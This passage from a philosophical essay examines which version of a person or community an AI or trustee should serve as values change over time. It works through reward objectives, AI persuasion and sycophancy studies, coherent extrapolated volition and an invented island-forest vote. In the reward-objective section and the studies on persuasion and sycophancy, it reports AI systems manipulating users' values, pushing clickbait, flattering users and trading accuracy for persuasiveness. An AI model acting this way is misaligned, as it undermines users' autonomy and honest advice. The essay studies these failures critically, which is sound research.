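| Initial reward | The person as she is at the start | Locks in her first values, or makes her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the machine | Gives up on helping her improve beyond that, and can still influence her badly |
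| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the machine must leave her development as it would have been | Often allows the machine to do nothing useful |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Still allows clickbait, and makes the machine less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version picked out as correct | Someone has to pick it, and serving it can turn her into someone else |
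| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Often allows only inaction |

Serving a person's initial values can trap them in bad ones, although it looks like the safest choice because the machine apparently gains nothing by changing them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine learns his preferences, it will keep him that way, and will convert him again if he recovers. Relearning his preferences regularly, as Hibbard's design does, may not free him, because each time he will ask to stay as he is. Serving initial values can also push people away from those values. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit about Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A machine that serves the original Derek will turn him into a poet and keep encouraging him, while the poet he has become gives every step a score of −10.

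The machine's planning horizon, or how many steps ahead it plans, does not solve the problem either. A short horizon rules out slow manipulation but favors clickbait, because the user clicks today and loses trust later. A long horizon takes that loss of trust into account but also gives the machine time to benefit from changing people. For a simple class of cases, Carroll and colleagues prove that if a person's long-run average score is higher after a change than it could be without one, a machine that adds up real-time scores will make the change whenever its horizon is long enough.

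ParetoUD, one of their own proposals, is the most cautious. A policy qualifies only if every version of the person expects it to do at least as well as having no machine. From the policies that qualify, the machine picks one that cannot be improved for any version without making it worse for another. This permits influence that every version welcomes, but it also gives each version a veto, including versions that may never exist. In Bob's case, the only policy that qualifies is doing nothing.

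Carroll and colleagues class coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward because it treats one version of a person's values as the correct one. The classification is fair in that respect, but their analysis covers only states that people can reach, and an idealised self may not be one of them.

The examples are deliberately tiny, so they prove that each objective can fail but not that it usually will. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without any theory of changing selves. A more serious limitation is that the reward functions cannot directly score a change from one θ to another, so Bob has no way to express that he would accept conversion by good evidence but not by tricks. Christman and Mele care about this distinction, and the model would need it to distinguish Bob from the boy at the piano.

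The model also measures influence against what would have happened if the machine had done nothing. For the town, the comparison is with what residents would have come to think without the firm's newspaper. They would have read another newspaper, whose owner probably had interests too.

### How much influence AI systems have

Researchers have begun to measure how much conversations with AI systems change people's minds. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or the language model GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81 per cent higher than in debates between two people. Without those facts, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a human.

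A much larger study, Hackenburg and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

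The loss of accuracy matters most for the trustee, because it suggests that some of the change came from false claims, which are the wrong kind of cause on almost any account. But these experiments measured opinions about policy after a single conversation, and an opinion on housing policy is much easier to change than a lifelong concern for the poor. The results also do not show what years of daily use would do.

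Other research bears more directly on values. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers about personal conflicts left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. Yet participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more, so they approved of what had changed them, as Gandhi does after each pill.

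The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that might lead users to distorted beliefs, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions that did not fit their values. A severe risk to value judgements appeared in roughly one conversation in 2,100. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would have nearly 500 such conversations. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly. The study measured the potential for harm, and could not follow people afterwards to see whether their values had changed.

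Influence can also make a population's values more uniform and harder to change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which language models learn beliefs from people and repeat them back, people become more confident in those beliefs, and the next models learn from those people. Simulations with AI agents produced this kind of entrenchment. In records of real conversations, the diversity of what users wrote dropped suddenly after new versions of GPT came out, and stayed lower. That fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because a new version may also attract different users or different tasks.

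If most of the town's residents talk to the same assistant before each review, the trustee's poll will partly measure the assistant's influence. Asking residents whether they are happy with its advice would probably not correct for this, because people may rate an answer highly for flattering them. The trustee could instead pay randomly chosen residents to spend several weeks discussing the hospital and the churches with speakers from both sides, without using the assistant, and then compare their votes with everyone else's. A large gap would not prove that the assistant had misled anyone, but it would be a reason to delay moving the money until the trustee had found out what the assistant had been telling people.

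## Finding out how much the choice of base changes the answer

The trustee needs to choose a base carefully only if different bases lead to different decisions. One way to find out is to apply several rules to the same community and compare the results.

### One community under several rules

In this invented example, an island community of 1,000 members owns a forest in common. They can leave it standing (option A) or fell it and sell the timber (option B). At the start, 70 per cent of members favour A. Membership turns over by 1 per cent a year, as in Ruth's town, so after 70 years 495 of the original members survive, and half of them favour A. The other 505 members are newcomers, born on the island or arrived from elsewhere, and 20 per cent of them favour A.

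| Whose values count | Calculation | Support for A |
|---|---|---|
| Original members, as they were at the start | 700 ÷ 1,000 | 70% |
| Surviving originals, as they are today | half of 495 | 50% |
| Everyone on the island today | (0.495 × 50%) + (0.505 × 20%) | 35% |
| Surviving originals, with past and present views weighted | (0.243 × 50%) + (0.757 × 70%) | 65% |

In the last row, the weight on a survivor's present view is the share of her original psychological links that remains. After 70 years at a loss of 2 per cent a year, that share is 0.98 to the power 70, or 0.243. Her original view gets the other 0.757.

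If a simple majority decides, counting either the original values or the weighted values saves the forest, counting the survivors' present values produces a tie, and counting the values of everyone alive today leads to felling. The rules all use the same facts about who thinks what, so a better opinion poll would not settle which result to follow.

A trustee who polled the island once a year and accepted any shift of less than one percentage point would accept the whole fall in support from 70 to 35 per cent over seventy years, since it averages only half a point a year. The same rule would have allowed support to fall almost to zero in that time. The twenty-point limit suggested for the town's deed would have stopped a steady fall after about forty years.

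These results depend most on the assumption that deaths and departures were unrelated to people's views, so that 70 per cent of the survivors favoured A at the start, like the original members as a whole. In a real community, most people still alive after seventy years would have been children or young adults at the start, and the young may have thought differently from their elders. If only 300 of the 495 survivors (61 per cent) had originally favoured A, the weighted result would fall from 65 to 58 per cent. The example also assumes that everyone loses psychological links at the same rate and that every vote counts equally, however strongly the voter feels. The assumed survival rate is generous, too. If only 300 original members were left, and half of them favoured A, support among everyone alive today would be 29 per cent.

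The voting rule can matter as much as the base. Felling an old forest is hard to reverse, so the islanders might require a two-thirds majority for it. Support for felling (B) under the four rules in the table is 30, 50, 65 and 35 per cent, so the forest would stand under all of them. But if keeping the forest (A) required two-thirds instead, it would pass only on the original values. A supermajority requirement can therefore stop the choice of base from affecting the result, but only by favouring one option from the start.

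### What reflection could do to the gap

The figures in the table are people's opinions as they stand. Extrapolating their values could bring the bases closer together.

Suppose some supporters of B believe that the forest does nothing to prevent floods, and would switch to A if they learned that it protects the village. If *s* is the share of a base that favours A, and *f* is the share of B's supporters who would switch, then

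support for A after learning = *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*)

If half of B's supporters in every group would switch, support for A rises to 85 per cent on the original values, 75 per cent among the survivors, 67 per cent among everyone alive today and 83 per cent on the weighted values. The gap between the highest and lowest figures shrinks by half, and every base now leads to saving the forest. A switch by slightly more than 23 per cent of B's supporters would be enough for that result, because the level of support can differ between bases as long as they all lead to the same decision.

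Reflection could also widen the gap. The original members may have grown up playing in the forest, while most newcomers grew up needing work. If reflection led 90 per cent of the originals but only 10 per cent of the newcomers to favour A, support for A would be 90 per cent with a base of originals and just under 50 per cent with a base of everyone alive today. The gap would be 40 points, compared with 35 before anyone reflected.

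If every plausible base would lead to the same decision after extrapolation, the trustee has little practical reason to ask whether the present islanders are the same population as the original one. But the answer can determine what happens to the forest if different bases would still lead to different decisions.

### Reasons to expect agreement

Yudkowsky expects extrapolated wishes to agree more than present ones, because many disagreements depend on things that extrapolation would correct. People guess differently about simple facts, so knowing more should reduce their disagreement. They settle for poor solutions to problems, so thinking faster should reduce it too. They also have impulses that would matter less to them if they were more like the people they wish they were.

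He also thinks that goodwill adds up in a way that hatred does not. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, so their wishes cancel out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well, so their wishes reinforce each other. This is a good reason to expect little support for cruelty, but it is less helpful with the forest, because an islander who loves all her neighbours may want to sell the timber and build them a clinic.

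*Change My View?* (2026) describes two theorems that give the argument about facts some mathematical support. Both concern ideally rational people who revise their probabilities as evidence comes in. Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that if two such people see the same complete and infinite sequence of evidence, and neither begins with dogmatic beliefs, their predictions of future events will converge. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two such people start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), then those current probabilities must be equal.

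No islander will ever see an infinite sequence of evidence, and people rarely start from the same probabilities. A bigger limitation is that both theorems concern beliefs about events, and islanders who come to agree on every prediction can still vote differently. Suppose two of them agree that felling the forest would earn £1 million and cause flood damage worth £600,000 on average. One sees no value in a standing forest apart from flood protection, so she votes for felling, which she thinks would leave the island £400,000 better off. The other thinks the forest is worth another £500,000 for its own sake, so he votes against felling, which he thinks would leave the island £100,000 worse off.

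Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, and he thinks it quite unlikely that there is a grand unifying theory of what to care about. If people's wishes did not agree, he would let the AI extrapolate somewhat further or try one alternative order for the steps. If that failed too, he would have the AI stop rather than force an answer.

Yudkowsky also admits that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to several stable endpoints, each the best by its own standard. The choice of base is part of the starting definition, so different bases could also lead to different endpoints. An AI could survey the endpoints to see whether one was obviously best. If none was, he would be content with any that gave people a good place to live. That is sensible when comparing good futures with human extinction, but it would not satisfy the islanders, who disagree about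 whether the island would be a good place to live without its forest.

He thinks agreement is more likely when the need is more obvious, so extrapolation might work for emergencies even if it could not settle disputes like this one. He also suggests that a whole population may be easier to predict than any one person. An AI might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree with a proposal, without knowing what each person would say. If the predicted ranges for every plausible base fell on the same side of the required majority, nobody would have to choose between the bases.

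### Agreeing on a decision without agreeing on values

People can accept the same plan for different reasons. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, people who refine a crude idea of what they want can turn a zero-sum conflict into one where both sides can gain. It also shows that refining that idea can raise what each side expects to get from bargaining.

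On the island, supporters of A might realise that they care mostly about the ancient trees in the upper forest, and supporters of B might realise that they mostly want the flat land near the harbour. Suppose each side gives 10 to its preferred option, 0 to the other side's, and 8 to a plan that keeps the upper forest and fells the lower. The table shows the average score of each plan for three of the bases.

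| Support for A in the base | Keep it all | Fell it all | Keep the upper forest only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 35% | 3.5 | 6.5 | 8.0 |

The compromise has the highest average whenever between 20 and 80 per cent of the base favours A, so it wins under every rule considered so far, including the weighted one, without anyone having to change sides. The choice of base would matter again if supporters of A thought felling any of the forest was a desecration and so scored the compromise at 0. Its average on the original values would then be 2.4, far below the 7.0 for keeping the whole forest. The proofs also assume that people can work out what they want with almost no time or effort, which is rarely true in a quarrel over land.

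Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives this kind of bargain a large role in humanity's future. Forethought thinks humanity is more likely to reach a very good future through partial agreement combined with trade or compromise than through widespread, accurate and motivational convergence ("WAM-convergence"). In WAM-convergence, most people with power come to understand what makes the future good and are significantly motivated to pursue it. But the terms of a bargain depend on who takes part. If only people alive today can bargain over the forest, the original members who have died get only what the living choose to give them.

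### Alternatives to a single endpoint

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, think that looking for a shared endpoint is a mistake. They object that coherent extrapolated volition treats moral disagreements as the result of misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our best selves would reject. In their view, people in a society may disagree fundamentally and still live together, because they have norms, courts and legislatures for handling conflict. Instead of searching for a shared goal, they would try to keep these mechanisms working well, which includes making sure that people who lose a decision still want to take part in society.

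One part of Leibo and colleagues' criticism seems unfair. They read Yudkowsky's story about al-Qaeda programmers as one in which the programmers and an atheist discover that they share a single extrapolated volition. But the two sides agree only on a procedure, which the programmers accept because they expect it to lead everyone to Islam. The story is a good example of Leibo and colleagues' own view that people can cooperate without sharing a goal.

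*Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) rejects what it calls the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics if they could talk for long enough under ideal conditions. The paper treats convergence as something to study, not to assume, and points out that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. For example, cultures disagree about whether a fair division gives everyone equal shares or depends on need, effort or rank. This is good evidence that ordinary schooling and discussion will not produce agreement, but weaker evidence about extrapolation, because nobody has ever had the knowledge or the centuries of thought that an idealised self would have.

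Islanders with a respected council could decide about the forest without extrapolating anyone's values, but they would still have to agree on who could vote for the council. Newcomers might elect a council that favoured felling the forest if they could vote as soon as they arrived, while a council elected under a twenty-year waiting period might keep it. The mechanisms that Leibo and colleagues recommend therefore also depend on a choice of base, although the islanders can revise that choice later.

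In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They do not assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. Instead, they envisage many people and institutions pursuing different goals, with many legitimate centres of oversight. Individuals and communities would choose what an AI system helped them achieve. For example, someone could ask for help living up to her long-term goals, but the system should not impose those goals on her.

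This works well where people can choose separately. One islander could have an assistant that encouraged her to pray, and her neighbour one that encouraged him to exercise, and nobody would have to decide which of them represented the island. But the islanders own the forest together. If "the community" is to choose, someone has to decide whether that means the original families, everyone living there now, or some combination. So Laukkonen and colleagues' approach would reduce the number of questions that need a shared base, but some would remain.

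Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose minimum standards for AI systems, which they call a floor. A system should aim to be competent, meaning that it solves people's actual problems, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Above this floor, it should adapt to people's different values. Kazeev and Phan argue that these standards do not depend on what humanity ultimately wants, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with accurate information, competence, honesty and predictable rules.

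They also point out that extrapolation requires accuracy and competence, because nobody can work out what people would want "if we knew more" without getting the facts right. Honesty is less secure under coherent extrapolated volition. If idealised humanity approved of lying to people for their own good, an AI that followed idealised humanity's wishes would lie. The floor would require the AI to be honest regardless of those wishes.

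The floor would stop an AI adviser from hiding the flood risk from the islanders, however many people wanted to hear that felling was safe. But it would not settle their dispute about the forest, because that dispute is about growth against conservation, which Kazeev and Phan give as an example of a legitimate disagreement that the floor leaves open.

The floor may also settle less than they hope. They worry that an AI system adapted to local values would approve of hitting children, which about 30 per cent of adults worldwide consider necessary for a proper upbringing. But parents may legally hit their children at home in more than 130 jurisdictions, so requiring the AI to be lawful would not rule out that approval there. Requiring it to be accurate would make it report the harm to children's development and mental health, but someone could accept that evidence and still care more about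 obedience. That disagreement would be about values, so the AI's advice would again depend on whose values counted.

### Evidence about convergence

Nobody can carry out a full extrapolation, so the evidence about whether people would agree is indirect. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modeled a community in which every member was guaranteed to reach reflective equilibrium. Even with numerous constraints on how members deliberated, they found it "surprisingly difficult" for the community to converge on a small number of equilibria. Other simulations have found that reflection increases agreement but does not bring everyone to the same view. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), some of these models use formal logic and others use simple classifiers, which sort cases into categories. A result that appeared in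 both kinds of model would be more convincing than a result from either alone.

Philosophers have spent far longer than most people thinking about personal identity, yet no account of it won a majority in the PhilPapers survey. This is weak evidence that people would still disagree after ideal reflection, since philosophers are far from ideal reasoners and may find a position harder to give up after a career spent defending it.

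Growing agreement over the centuries would also be hard to interpret. Two peoples may come to share a moral view because one conquered the other or because both depend on the same trade. Agreement of either kind would not show that good arguments lead people to the same conclusion, so historians would have to find out why the views changed.

The island's trustee could hold the kind of discussion suggested for the town, with randomly chosen original members and newcomers all given the same flood records. The trustee could then compare the gap between the two groups with the 30 points at the start. If support for A rose by ten points in each group, the gap would not change, and most of the islanders alive today would still favour felling. If support rose to 65 per cent among the originals and 60 per cent among the newcomers, about 62 per cent of everyone alive today would favour A, and it would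 matter much less which of them counted. The original members who have died cannot take part, so any claim about what they would have concluded would still be a prediction.

The trustee should also check how much the results vary within a single group. Suppose two large panels of newcomers hear the same speakers in different orders, and one ends with 55 per cent for A and the other with 25 per cent. The speaking order would then matter as much as the original difference between the two groups. In Yudkowsky's terms, the extrapolation would have a large spread, and the trustee would need a more reliable method before the choice of base could mean much.

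A trustee who has seen the results for every base can choose the one that gives the answer they prefer. The trustee should therefore name a base and the required majority before running the comparison, then publish the results for all the bases. If the results all support the same decision, nobody can change it by disputing the trustee's choice of base. If they support different decisions, the islanders can see which choice they need to argue about.
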